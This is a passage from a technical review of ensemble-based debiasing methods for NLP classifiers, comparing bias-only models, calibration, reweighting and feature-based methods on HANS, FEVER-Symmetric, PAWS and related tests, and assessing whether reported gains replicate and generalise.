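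READ works best when the main and bias-only models share only a few layers. When they shared all 12, making the bias-only model as large as the main one, READ still roughly matched the best previous accuracy on HANS and remained effective on PAWS. Wang and colleagues conclude that a bias-only model isn't necessarily weak, but they don't claim this for FEVER-Symmetric.

It isn't obvious why this works, because the bias-only model trains on the full input with the ordinary loss, and nothing confines it to shortcuts. If it learned the entire task, dividing its prediction out would leave the main model with a uniform distribution. Judging by READ's in-distribution scores, the bias-only model seems to learn part of the task even in the best version. That version raises HANS accuracy from plain BERT's 60.2% to 73.1%, but lowers in-distribution accuracy from 84.8% to 79.6% on MNLI and from 87.0%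 to 79.2% on FEVER.

### When a weak model learns something else

To check what their small-sample models learn, Utama and colleagues trained ten of them on MNLI with different random seeds. They split the development set into pairs that a hand-built overlap classifier gets right and pairs that it gets wrong. The models scored 79% to 85% on the first group and 56% to 59% on the second. A split based on a hypothesis-only classifier gave 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%. Training also produced a model that never got beyond chance, but such a model is easy to notice and replace.

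The gaps confirm that these models use both shortcuts fairly consistently. But on examples where a shortcut fails, they still score well above the 33% expected from guessing, so they must have learned something else. That could be the other shortcut or real evidence about how the two sentences relate, and the ensemble would discourage the main model from using either.

**The task may be easier to learn than the bias.** *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that whether a simple feature is the bias depends on the task. In the coloured-digits data, a weak model learns colour before shape, which is useful if the task is to recognise digits. But if the task is to name the colour, the weak model learns the right feature and the ensemble pushes the main model towards the shape of the digit. The method cannot distinguish these two cases from the training data alone.

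**The bias may be hard to learn.** Zhao and colleagues trained bias-only models of different sizes for known shortcuts and combined each with BERT-base (110 million parameters) in a product of experts. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails. The simple bias-only model is a small neural network for FEVER and logistic regression for MNLI.

| Bias-only model | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, evidence only | MNLI, full word overlap |
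|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 88.1 | 28.6 |
| Simple model | 87.8 | 94.2 | 38.9 |
| BERT-tiny | 86.9 | 96.0 | 45.3 |
| BERT-mini | 86.8 | 95.0 | 43.0 |
| BERT-small | 87.7 | 94.4 | 40.7 |
| BERT-medium | 87.2 | 94.4 | 36.8 |
| BERT-base | 89.8 | 93.9 | 37.8 |

BERT-tiny works best against word overlap, but the largest model works best against the wording of the claim. This is plausible because overlap is one simple relation, while many different phrases in a claim can predict its label. The experiment uses only three runs per model, and some differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Choosing the best size also requires a set of examples that break the shortcut, which designers don't have if they don't know what the shortcut is.

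Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, found a similar pattern on FEVER. With a loss that adds ordinary cross-entropy to the product, the main model scored 62.6% on FEVER-Symmetric when the bias-only model was BERT-tiny, and 65.2% when it was a BERT-base that received only the claim. The two bias-only models differ in input as well as size, so the gain may come from knowing where the bias is.

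Weak models can also miss one shortcut while capturing another. Meissner and colleagues collected MNLI development pairs whose hypothesis contains a negative word but is still entailed. Plain BERT scored 78.5% on them. Standard debiasing lowered this to 74.8% with the small-sample model and 72.4% with BERT-tiny, even though both raised HANS accuracy. All the pairs are entailed, so a general shift away from "entailment" could explain part of the loss. Debiasing with a hypothesis-only model gave 79.0%, slightly above plain BERT, but this test used the team's own method, which switches off selected weights in an already trained BERT instead of retraining it.

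**Difficult examples may be mislabelled.** Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, argue that a model's errors and losses reflect label noise and ordinary difficulty as well as bias, but they don't measure how much. For illustration, suppose that a shortcut gives the right label for 950 of 1,000 examples in a task with two labels, and that annotators mislabel 2% at random. A model that follows the shortcut appears to be wrong on 49 of the 50 real exceptions and on 19 mislabelled examples where the shortcut is in fact right. Wrong labels therefore make up 28% of its apparent errors, compared with 2% of the data. A method that gives errors extra weight amplifies these wrong labels by the same factor as the real exceptions.

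### How confident should the bias-only model be?

Even a bias-only model that has learned the right shortcut can distort the main model's training if its probabilities are wrong. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of the predictions it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct. Utama and colleagues deliberately look for a badly overconfident model, one that is right 60% to 70% of the time but gives nearly all its predictions a probability above 0.9.

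The product of experts divides the bias-only probability out of the full prediction, so an error in the bias-only model's confidence distorts the result. Suppose the true probability of "paraphrase" is 70% given the shortcut alone and 90% given the full input. Division gives $0.9/0.7$ for "paraphrase" and $0.1/0.3$ for the other label, or 79% and 21% after rescaling. If the bias-only model assigns "paraphrase" 95% instead of 70%, the results are 32% and 68%. The main model then learns the wrong answer, even though the bias-only model picks the same label in both cases.

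Xiong and colleagues prove a general version of this for two equally common labels. They define the bias-only model's calibration error as the gap between the probability it assigns to a label and the label's actual frequency among examples given that probability. Once this error exceeds a threshold, the debiased model gives the answer supported by the relevant features less often as the error grows. The threshold is higher when the relevant features determine the label more clearly, so calibration should matter more for tasks where people disagree about the labels. Like the derivation of the product, the theorem assumes that biased and relevant features are independent given the label. It also assumes that the main model minimises the loss exactly, which real training only approximates.

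The team therefore adds a calibration stage between training the bias-only model and training the main one. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores $z$ by a learned number $T$:

$$\tilde q = \operatorname{softmax}(z/T).$$

If $T$ is 2, probabilities of 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025 become about 0.76, 0.12 and 0.12. The gradual weakening in self-debiasing is the same operation with $T = 1/\alpha$, but it sets $T$ by a fixed schedule instead of fitting it to observed frequencies. The other technique, Dirichlet calibration, applies a learned matrix and offset to the log probabilities before the softmax, so it can also change which label is most probable.

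In the table, calibration error is the average gap in percentage points between predicted probabilities and label frequencies. Each cell gives the value without calibration, with temperature scaling and with Dirichlet calibration. All accuracies are for BERT trained with the product of experts.

| Bias-only model | Calibration error | Out-of-distribution test | Accuracy on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, claim only | 7.1 / 6.2 / 1.7 | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 62.0 / 63.3 / 65.9 |
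| MNLI, overlap features | 9.8 / 7.7 / 4.5 | HANS | 68.1 / 69.1 / 70.7 |
| MNLI, small sample | 7.4 / 3.1 / 1.5 | HANS | 69.0 / 69.9 / 70.7 |
| MNLI, hypothesis only | 3.0 / 2.4 / 0.9 | Hard pairs chosen by a hypothesis-only classifier | 79.4 / 79.6 / 79.4 |

Accuracy rises with better calibration in the first three rows and hardly changes in the last, where the calibration error was already small. Calibrating the small-sample model also raised ordinary MNLI accuracy from 80.7% to 82.3%. High confidence is therefore not an advantage in itself. The early checkpoint that Utama and colleagues rejected gave nearly uniform predictions, which provided little information, but a model's predictions can be informative without 90% confidence.

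It is less clear how much of this comes from confidence alone. Dirichlet calibration also made all the bias-only models more accurate, which may explain part of its larger gains. Temperature scaling is the cleaner test because it leaves the predicted labels unchanged. It gained about 1 point in each of the first three rows, less than or close to the standard deviation over the five runs. Both techniques lowered HANS accuracy with learned-mixin, whose gate already rescales the bias-only predictions. Further experiments on images gave inconsistent improvements. Xiong and colleagues suggest that image classes are less ambiguous than labels such as "neutral", which would fit their theorem.

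### Not every easy example is biased

*Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2021) challenges the practice of giving less weight to every example that the bias-only model solves. Modarressi and colleagues summarise its finding as that the main model handles many of these examples differently from the bias-only model. The main model may already be using the relevant evidence in them, in which case reducing their weight wastes training data.

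A bias-only model can make correct predictions without using a shortcut. Suppose that, on a task with three equally common labels, it solves some examples through a shortcut and guesses on the others. If its accuracy is 65%, it solves 47.5% of the examples through the shortcut and guesses another 17.5% correctly, so more than a quarter of its correct predictions are lucky guesses. A calibrated model would give these guesses low probabilities, so the examples would keep most of their weight, but an overconfident model would mark them as biased.

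*Guide the Learner* responds by comparing how the two models reach their predictions. For each word, it multiplies the word's input vector by the gradient of the predicted label's score with respect to that vector, and takes the length of the result as the word's importance. It does this for both models and computes the cosine similarity $c$ of the two lists, which is near 1 if the models rely on the same words in similar proportions. The loss then mixes the product of experts with ordinary cross-entropy:

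$$L = s\,L_{\text{product}} + \lambda\,(1-s)\,L_{\text{main}}, \qquad s = c^{\,(e_y^{\beta})}.$$

Here $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are hyperparameters, and $e_y$ is the probability the ensemble assigns to the correct label. If the ensemble is confidently right, $s$ is close to $c$. A main model that relies on the same words as the bias-only model then trains mostly on the product, while one that relies on other words trains mostly in the ordinary way. If the ensemble is confidently wrong, $s$ is close to 1, and the main model trains mostly on the product regardless of the similarity.

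Modarressi and colleagues reran the competing methods because the available code gave results that differed substantially from the published ones. Trained on MNLI, their method reached 68.1% on HANS and 82.8% in distribution. The plain product reached 68.0% and 81.1%, and the fixed mixture of product loss and cross-entropy used by Sanh and colleagues reached 66.6% and 83.3%. Adding ordinary cross-entropy to the loss is thus enough to recover much of the in-distribution accuracy. On FEVER-Symmetric, similarity scores raised accuracy from 65.2% to 67.0%, with standard deviations of about 2 points over six runs. Together, these results are modest evidence for using word importance.

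### Finding the bias in the main model's features

Two recent methods from the same group use the features of a normally trained network, rather than a bias-only classifier, to look for bias-conflicting examples. *Let Samples Speak* introduces one of them, NSF ("neutralizing spurious features"), which computes the average feature vector for each class and looks for examples that are closer to another class's average than to their own. NSF assumes that a strong shortcut causes this, as when the features of a waterbird on land are closer to the landbird average.

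A simplified model explains when this works. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the shortcut $s$ agree with it with probability $\rho$. An example's features are $(Bs,\, y,\, \text{noise})$, where $B$ is the strength of the shortcut. The average for class $y$ is $((2\rho-1)By,\, y,\, 0)$. Subtracting the squared distance to the other class's average from the squared distance to the example's own gives

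$$d = -4\left[1 + (2\rho-1)\,B^2\,s\,y\right].$$

This is positive only if the shortcut contradicts the label ($sy = -1$) and $(2\rho-1)B^2 > 1$. If the shortcut is right 95% of the time, $B$ has to exceed about 1.05, so the shortcut need only be slightly stronger than the relevant feature. If it is right 60% of the time, $B$ has to exceed 2.24. Shortcuts below the threshold are not detected. This model assumes that the relevant feature always equals the label, so it has no mislabelled or ambiguous examples. In real data, such examples can also lie near the wrong average.

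NSF then averages the two groups within each class with equal weight, which cancels the shortcut's contribution in the simplified model. NSF learns to rescale and shift each feature so that examples move towards these averages, and trains a new final layer on the adjusted features. The rest of the network stays fixed.

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* extends this with a method called CHORD, which also uses several other pretrained networks. Each network splits every class into typical examples and outliers according to its own features. CHORD then learns a transformation of the main model's features that reduces the difference between the two groups. It treats outliers that move back to their labelled class as likely bias-conflicting examples and gives them more weight when training the new final layer. This test should give less support to a grouping that comes from noise in one network.

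The table gives accuracy on the worst group, where a group is a combination of label and shortcut. CelebA contains photographs of faces in which gender predicts hair colour. CivilComments contains online comments labelled for toxicity, with groups defined by the demographic identities they mention. In MNLI, the shortcut is the presence of negative words.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
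|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 68.1 | 57.1 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| NSF | 91.1 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 79.5 |
| CHORD | 93.1 | 89.1 | 75.3 | 80.5 |

One CHORD experiment tested whether the other networks contribute real information by replacing all their groupings on CelebA with random ones of the same size. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.1% to 75.3%. But in a different test, adding a single random grouping to the main model's own raised accuracy from 82.4% to between 83.2% and 83.8%, so a small gain from an additional network is weak evidence that it has found the bias. Replacing the distance rule with prediction errors, as in *Just Train Twice*, still gave 84.5% with CHORD's other steps in place, so errors can be a useful starting point if a later step filters them.

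Some recent work still uses bias-only models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains one on the hypothesis, although for a known bias. NSF and CHORD have no bias-only model, but they still infer the bias from an ordinary network's errors. They also keep that network's features, so they can help only if those features already contain the evidence the task requires.

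## How large are the gains on tests built for the targeted bias?

The founding papers report gains of about 2 to 13 points on matched test sets, which break the shortcut that the bias-only model captures. Clark and colleagues also used two such tests for reading comprehension, where a system has to find the answer to a question in a passage. Adversarial SQuAD adds to each passage a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it, which misleads models that pick the sentence sharing the most words with the question. TriviaQA-CP leaves all questions about places out of the training data and tests only on those questions, so a model that has learned to prefer other kinds of answer does badly.

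The table gives the scores of plain and debiased models. The rows down to TriviaQA-CP come from Clark and colleagues, and the rest from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. UpDn is the visual question answering network from the adversarial experiments, and BiDAF is a recurrent network for reading comprehension. SQuAD scores measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and TriviaQA scores measure the share of exact matches. All other scores are accuracies. "Yes" in the last column means the team chose a setting by its score on the matched test, which inflates the result.

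| Matched test | Main model | Method | Matched test, plain → debiased | Ordinary test, plain → debiased | Tuned on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | UpDn | Learned-mixin | 39.2 → 48.7 | not reported | No |
| VQA-CP v2 | UpDn | Learned-mixin +H | 39.2 → 52.1 | not reported | Yes |
| HANS | BERT | Reweighting | 62.4 → 69.2 | 84.2 → 83.5 | No |
| HANS | BERT | Product of experts | 62.4 → 67.9 | 84.2 → 83.0 | No |
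| Adversarial SQuAD | BiDAF | Product of experts | 42.5 → 47.2 | 80.6 → 78.6 | No |
| Adversarial SQuAD | BiDAF | Learned-mixin +H | 42.5 → 51.8 | 80.6 → 75.9 | Yes |
| TriviaQA-CP, places | BiDAF | Product of experts | 41.2 → 44.4 | 59.3 → 60.0 | No |
| TriviaQA-CP, places | BiDAF | Learned-mixin +H | 41.2 → 47.8 | 59.3 → 57.7 | Yes |
| FEVER-Symmetric | BERT | Product of experts | 56.5 → 66.3 | 86.0 → 86.5 | No |
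| HANS | BERT | Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 61.9 → 69.3 | 84.5 → 84.0 | No |
| HANS | BERT | Debiased focal loss, γ = 3 | 61.9 → 72.0 | 84.5 → 82.8 | Yes |
| SNLI-hard | BERT | Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 80.5 → 83.0 | 90.5 → 89.6 | No |
| SNLI-hard | InferSent | Product of experts | 68.9 → 73.7 | 84.2 → 80.4 | No |

The untuned gains in the table range from 2.5 to 9.8 points, which still leaves the models far from solving the tests. A model that only follows the shortcut scores 50% on both HANS and FEVER-Symmetric, and the best untuned scores there are 69% and 66%.

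No method is best on every test. On VQA-CP, reweighting and the product of experts each gained less than a point, while learned-mixin gained 9.5 points. On HANS with BERT, reweighting beat every ensemble Clark and colleagues tried, including learned-mixin, which reached 64.0%. RUBi's mask, designed for visual question answering, gained 1.1 points on FEVER-Symmetric and almost nothing on HANS or on SNLI-hard with BERT. A designer who can't see the test scores doesn't know which method to pick, so the best result on each test overstates the gain to expect in practice.

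On the two reading tasks, learned-mixin's gain came entirely from the tuned entropy penalty. Without the penalty, it scored 42.3% on Adversarial SQuAD and 41.2% on the TriviaQA-CP questions about places, no better than plain training. The design of the bias-only model also relied on knowledge of the test. For Adversarial SQuAD, this model scores each sentence by the words it shares with the question. The version in the table ignores pronouns and numbers because the added sentences never share those with the question. With a version that counts all words, the product of experts scored 44.4% instead of 47.2%, and learned-mixin with the penalty scored 48.3% instead of 51.8%.

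The product of experts with two bias-only models, one for the wording of the hypothesis and one for word overlap, gained 1.1 points on MNLI-hard and 6.2 on HANS. Training against hypothesis wording alone gained 1.7 points on MNLI-hard, and training against word overlap alone gained 4.4 on HANS. Combining the two therefore gave a slightly smaller gain on MNLI-hard and a larger one on HANS.

### Why accuracy on ordinary data falls

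The shortcut still works on an ordinary test set, so a model that ignores it loses accuracy there. We can measure this loss on the easy pairs in the SNLI test set. SNLI-hard contains about a third of the test pairs, so we can calculate accuracy on the remaining, easy pairs from the accuracies on the full set and on SNLI-hard.

| Training on SNLI | Hard pairs | Easy pairs (implied) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
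| BERT, plain | 80.5 | about 95 | 90.5 |
| BERT, debiased focal loss | 83.0 | about 93 | 89.6 |
| InferSent, plain | 68.9 | about 92 | 84.2 |
| InferSent, product of experts | 73.7 | about 84 | 80.4 |
| InferSent, debiased focal loss | 73.1 | about 74 | 73.5 |

BERT gained about as much accuracy on the hard pairs as it lost on the easy ones, but there are twice as many easy pairs, so its overall accuracy fell. For InferSent, the weaker network, the debiased focal loss nearly closed the gap between easy and hard pairs, but mainly by lowering accuracy on the easy pairs by about 18 points, a far larger drop than BERT's. A smaller gap between two test sets therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned the task better.

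Part of this loss is unavoidable for a model that does not use the shortcut. Confidence regularisation is meant to avoid the rest, which comes from the weaker training signal on biased examples. *Mind the Trade-off* compares confidence regularisation with the product of experts, using the same bias-only models and averaging most scores over five runs. Each cell below gives the matched score, then the ordinary one.

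| Matched test | Plain BERT | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.1 / 84.6 | 69.2 / 83.0 | 69.1 / 84.7 |
| MNLI-hard | 76.8 / 84.6 | 79.8 / 82.8 | 78.3 / 84.1 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 57.9 / 85.8 | 61.7 / 83.3 | 60.5 / 86.4 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 64.4 / 85.8 | 65.5 / 83.3 | 66.2 / 86.4 |

On HANS, confidence regularisation matched the product's gain of 8 points without losing accuracy on MNLI, which suggests the product's loss there was mostly avoidable. On MNLI-hard and the first version of FEVER-Symmetric, it gained less than the product but kept more accuracy on the ordinary test sets. It also made BERT less overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on MNLI fell from 9.0 percentage points to 5.4 with confidence regularisation and to 7.7 with the product.

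The trade-off is worse on paraphrases. Plain BERT, trained on Quora questions, correctly classified 96.9% of the duplicates in PAWS but only 9.8% of the non-duplicates. With the product of experts, these figures were 71.0% and 49.9%, and with confidence regularisation they were 91.0% and 19.8%. If both kinds of pair count equally, average accuracy was 53.4% for plain training, 60.5% for the product of experts and 55.4% for confidence regularisation. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50%. For the product of experts, a 26-point loss on duplicates offset most of the 40-point gain on non-duplicates.

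Confidence regularisation worked better when the training data contained more exceptions to the shortcut. With 2,500 PAWS pairs added to the Quora training data, confidence regularisation reached 77.1% on the remaining PAWS pairs, compared with 71.6% for plain BERT trained on the same data.

### How much do HANS scores vary between runs?

Neural networks start from random weights and see their training examples in random order, so two runs of the same procedure give different models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their HANS scores varied widely on one kind of sentence pair.

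| Kind of overlap in HANS | Entailed pairs, mean | Non-entailed pairs, mean | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, any order | 96 | 28 | 12 | 5–55 |
| Unbroken stretch of the premise | 99 | 5 | 2 | 1–14 |
| Complete grammatical unit | 99 | 13 | 4 | 3–24 |

*The standard deviation and range are for non-entailed pairs.*

Accuracy on pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66% across runs. The MNLI score doesn't reflect this variation, so designers can't use it to pick the runs that generalise well.

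Runs seem to reach different kinds of solution by chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the runs that do well on reordered words and the runs that fail lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. An average over a few runs therefore depends on how many land in each basin. The way the test is built adds to the instability. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) explains that template-built sets contain many near-identical examples, which a model tends to get right or wrong together. The 30,000 pairs in HANS therefore amount to far fewer independent questions.

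McCoy and colleagues give no standard deviation for HANS as a whole, but it can be estimated from the table. The six groups of pairs are equal in size, so the overall standard deviation is about 2.1 points if the groups vary independently, and about 3.0 if the three non-entailed groups rise and fall together. This standard deviation is used to calculate the standard error of a gain, which is the typical difference that chance alone would produce between a plain and a debiased average. The estimates below assume that debiased models vary as much as plain ones.

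| Method | Source | Runs | Gain on HANS | Estimated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Clark and colleagues | not stated | 6.8 | 3.0–4.2 if one run |
| Learned-mixin | Clark and colleagues | not stated | 1.6 | 3.0–4.2 if one run |
| Product of experts | *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* | 4 | 4.4 | 1.5–2.1 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* | 4 | 7.4 | 1.5–2.1 |
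| Learned-mixin | *Mind the Trade-off* | 5 | 3.8 | 1.3–1.9 |
| Product of experts | *Mind the Trade-off* | 5 | 8.1 | 1.3–1.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | *Mind the Trade-off* | 5 | 8.0 | 1.3–1.9 |

The averaged gains of 7 to 8 points are clearly larger than chance would produce. The gains of about 4 points are two to three standard errors above zero, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence. Clark and colleagues noticed the high variance and suspected that the ensembles increased it. Their numbers alone aren't enough to show that reweighting beats the product on HANS, since the two differ by only 1.3 points.

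The gains are also largest where chance matters least. With confidence regularisation, accuracy rose by 13.8 points on pairs with an unbroken stretch and by 9.3 on pairs with a grammatical unit, but by only 0.9 on reordered words. For unbroken stretches, average accuracy including entailed pairs was 66.5%. None of the 100 plain models got more than 14% of the non-entailed pairs right, so none can have averaged more than 57%.

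Baselines differ between papers, however. The 100 plain models average about 57% on HANS overall, while the plain models in the debiasing papers score 61% to 62%. A gain measured against another paper's baseline could be wrong by about as much as the smaller effects in the table.

### Have later experiments reproduced the gains?

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) provides the best recent check. It ran several older methods on BERT with five random seeds to compare them with its own new method. Each cell gives the score on the out-of-distribution set first, then the score on ordinary data.

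| Training data and test | Plain BERT | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, HANS | 62.4 / 84.9 | 69.7 / 83.8 | 71.9 / 84.7 |
| FEVER, FEVER-Symmetric | 55.9 / 88.4 | 61.9 / 86.5 | 62.4 / 87.1 |
| QQP, PAWS | 33.8 / 90.2 | 51.3 / 89.1 | 52.7 / 89.8 |

The gains on HANS replicate well. With the product of experts, different teams all report scores between 66% and 70%, compared with 61% to 62% for plain BERT.

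Re-runs did not reproduce the 9.8-point gain on FEVER-Symmetric. *Mind the Trade-off* reports 61.7% for the product of experts on the first version of the test, Xiong and colleagues obtained 62.0% before calibration, and Korakakis and colleagues obtained 61.9%, all more than 4 points below the original 66.3%. The re-runs in *Mind the Trade-off* and by Korakakis and colleagues also lost about 2 points on ordinary FEVER data, where the original gained half a point. The teams built their claim-only models differently, which may explain part of the gap, but 4 to 6 points is a safer estimate of the gain on FEVER-Symmetric.

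The product gains 17.5 points on PAWS, but both debiased models still score well below a rule that always answers "not a paraphrase". That rule would score about 69%, because fewer than a third of the Quora pairs in PAWS are paraphrases.

Other recent papers add less evidence. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) copies its reweighting, product-of-experts and confidence-regularisation scores from earlier work, so its comparison isn't a new replication. Its own method uses a bias-only model to decide how often to mask suspicious words during training. This raised HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 68.6% and left MNLI accuracy at 84.5%. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports HANS gains of up to 12.6 points, but its method retrains a classifier's last layer on balanced groups of examples and uses no bias-only ensemble.

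Despite its title, the April 2026 study *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* used the reweighting scheme described earlier, so its results don't support the ensemble approach. It trained ELECTRA-small, a pretrained language model with 14 million weights, on SNLI. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was 89.3% with plain training and 89.1% with reweighting. With reweighting, the model gave the same label as a hypothesis-only model on 45.0% of pairs, down from 49.9%.

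The hypothesis-only model is the weak point. Its accuracy is 57.7% in the paper's abstract but 45.8% in the results table, and both figures are below the 63% to 69% that earlier hypothesis-only models reached. The agreement scores fit only the lower figure. A perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model as often as that model is right. If that were 57.7% of the time, the plain classifier's 49.9% agreement would mean that it followed the hypothesis less than a perfect classifier would. If it is 45.8%, the drop in agreement from 49.9% to 45.0% suggests that reweighting removed most of the excess. But the hypothesis-only model missed much of the shortcut, so we can't tell from agreement with it whether the main model still uses the rest.

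The study used no independent out-of-distribution set, not even SNLI-hard. Its test on difficult pairs used 150 examples with negation and word overlap, selected from the SNLI test set, and it reports 82.7% with reweighting and 78.9% without. The difference is about six examples, and 78.9% isn't a possible score on 150 examples, since 118 correct answers give 78.7% and 119 give 79.3%. The paper also claims gains of 1.6 to 3.3 points on its own behavioural tests but gives no scores for them, and the figure comparing debiasing strengths is labelled "simulated". Given these problems and the lack of repeated runs, the study can't show whether reweighting made the classifier more robust.

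## Do the gains carry over to other test sets?

A matched test measures reliance on a single shortcut. If debiasing makes a classifier depend more on the real evidence, its accuracy should also rise on tests that break other shortcuts and on datasets that other people collected for the same task. For BERT-sized models, these wider gains were small or absent, and training against one shortcut sometimes lowered accuracy on tests for another.

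### One bias at a time

Liu and colleagues (2020) made the broadest comparison for natural language inference. They trained BERT on MNLI and debiased it against three shortcuts in separate runs, using both reweighting and the product of experts. They reused the bias-only model of Clark and colleagues for word overlap. For the wording of the hypothesis, they trained RoBERTa, a later model with BERT's design and more pretraining, on hypotheses alone, and it labelled 60.4% of MNLI pairs correctly. The bias-only model for sentence length received only the lengths of the two sentences and the mean and difference of those lengths. It reached 41.3%, about 6 points above always guessing the most common label.

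The team tested every model on HANS, on SNLI-hard and on five other adversarial sets:

- Surface patterns: about 370 MNLI pairs in which a telltale phrase in the hypothesis points to the wrong label.
- Misleading words: about 650 pairs on which single words and word pairs lead a simple classifier to the wrong label.
- Word meaning: 9,900 pairs that differ in a few words, such as a word and its antonym.
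- Swapped sentences: 9,800 MNLI pairs with premise and hypothesis exchanged. A contradiction must remain one, and no other pair may become one.
- Added length: 9,800 pairs padded with empty phrases such as "and true is true".

They also averaged the scores on four general datasets: RTE, an older collection of entailment pairs; SICK; SciTail, drawn from science questions; and a diagnostic set from the GLUE benchmark. The diagnostic score is a correlation coefficient, so the average isn't strictly an accuracy. Each cell below gives the score with reweighting, then with the product of experts.

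| Test | Plain BERT | Against word overlap | Against hypothesis wording | Against sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 / 71.0 | 65.7 / 63.8 | 56.9 / 59.5 |
| SNLI-hard | 72.2 | 70.9 / 71.4 | 72.6 / 71.8 | 72.6 / 72.3 |
| Surface patterns | 73.9 | 70.6 / 70.1 | 74.7 / 73.0 | 75.2 / 73.3 |
| Misleading words | 65.4 | 64.8 / 64.2 | 67.1 / 68.9 | 64.9 / 66.9 |
| Word meaning | 85.6 | 87.0 / 87.8 | 86.0 / 85.0 | 85.7 / 85.5 |
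| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | 81.8 / 81.7 | 82.0 / 82.3 | 81.3 / 83.7 |
| Added length | 82.2 | 82.3 / 81.7 | 81.6 / 81.1 | 82.6 / 82.7 |
| General average | 58.0 | 56.8 / 56.6 | 57.5 / 56.7 | 57.9 / 57.5 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 84.2 / 82.8 | 84.3 / 83.3 | 80.3 / 80.9 |

Debiasing against word overlap raised HANS accuracy by 5 to 7 points, in line with other studies. It also helped on the word-meaning pairs, which makes sense because those pairs share most of their words. But accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points on the surface patterns and by about 1 point on SNLI-hard, so the model seems to have relied more on the wording of the hypothesis.

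Only debiasing against word overlap clearly raised accuracy on the tests for its own bias, though Liu and colleagues write that every kind of debiasing did. When the target was hypothesis wording, reweighting raised accuracy by less than a point on SNLI-hard and on the surface-pattern tests, and the product of experts lowered it slightly on both. Debiasing against sentence length raised accuracy on the padded pairs by half a point at most.

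All six debiased models scored slightly below plain BERT on the general average, by 0.1 to 1.4 points.

These scores are medians of three runs. If HANS scores vary between runs as much as estimated in the previous section, two such medians would typically differ by 2 to 3 points by chance. The product's 7-point gain against overlap and reweighting's 7-point loss against length are both well outside that range, but the product's 4-point loss against length is less certain. The surface-pattern set is small, so a drop of 3.8 points is only 14 pairs, though both methods show a similar drop.

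The length classifier is right only 41% of the time, so it should give nearly uniform probabilities, and training with it should differ little from plain training. Yet it lowered the score on MNLI itself by about 3 points, and the reweighted model did better on the padded pairs than on ordinary MNLI pairs. The length classifier may have been overconfident, or something else may have gone wrong in training. The loss on HANS may therefore not come entirely from the model trading one shortcut for another.

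Liu and colleagues also used 30 runs of ten ordinary models to check which test scores rise and fall together. HANS scores correlated more closely with scores on the misleading-word and swapped-sentence tests than with the others. But when the team debiased BERT against overlap, HANS accuracy rose while accuracy on those two tests fell slightly. Stronger models tend to do better on many tests at once, so a correlation across models doesn't predict how debiasing will affect those tests.

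### How removing one shortcut can promote another

Reweighting changes how often each shortcut works in the effective training set, which is the training set as weighted by the loss. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and two equally common labels, and that sentence length points to the right label for 80% of the pairs and word overlap for 68%. A calibrated length-only model gives its preferred label a probability of 0.8, so a pair has weight 0.2 if length points to the right label and 0.8 if it points to the wrong one.

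The effect on word overlap depends on whether the two shortcuts fail on the same pairs. The table compares three invented datasets. Each cell gives the number of pairs, then that number multiplied by the weight.

| Length | Overlap | Weight | Fail mostly on different pairs | Fail independently | Fail often on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.2 | 500 → 100 | 544 → 109 | 600 → 120 |
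| right | wrong | 0.2 | 300 → 60 | 256 → 51 | 200 → 40 |
| wrong | right | 0.8 | 180 → 144 | 136 → 109 | 80 → 64 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.8 | 20 → 16 | 64 → 51 | 120 → 96 |
| **Length is right** | | | 80% → 50% | 80% → 50% | 80% → 50% |
| **Overlap is right** | | | 68% → 76% | 68% → 68% | 68% → 57.5% |

In all three datasets, the weights make length useless as a predictor, as intended. If the two shortcuts fail on different pairs, overlap is correct on most of the pairs where length predicts the wrong label, so giving those pairs more weight makes overlap a better predictor. If the shortcuts often fail on the same pairs, debiasing against length also weakens overlap.

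Reweighting can give overlap more influence even when it doesn't make overlap more reliable. A classifier that uses only these two cues has to choose between them on pairs where they disagree. Before reweighting, length is right more often than overlap on these pairs in every dataset (256 against 136 in the middle one), so the classifier follows length. After reweighting, overlap is right more often (109 against 51), so the classifier follows overlap and would do badly on a test such as HANS. The product of experts has the same optimum here, because there are only two labels. The main model avoids switching to overlap only if it learns real evidence that outweighs this remaining shortcut.

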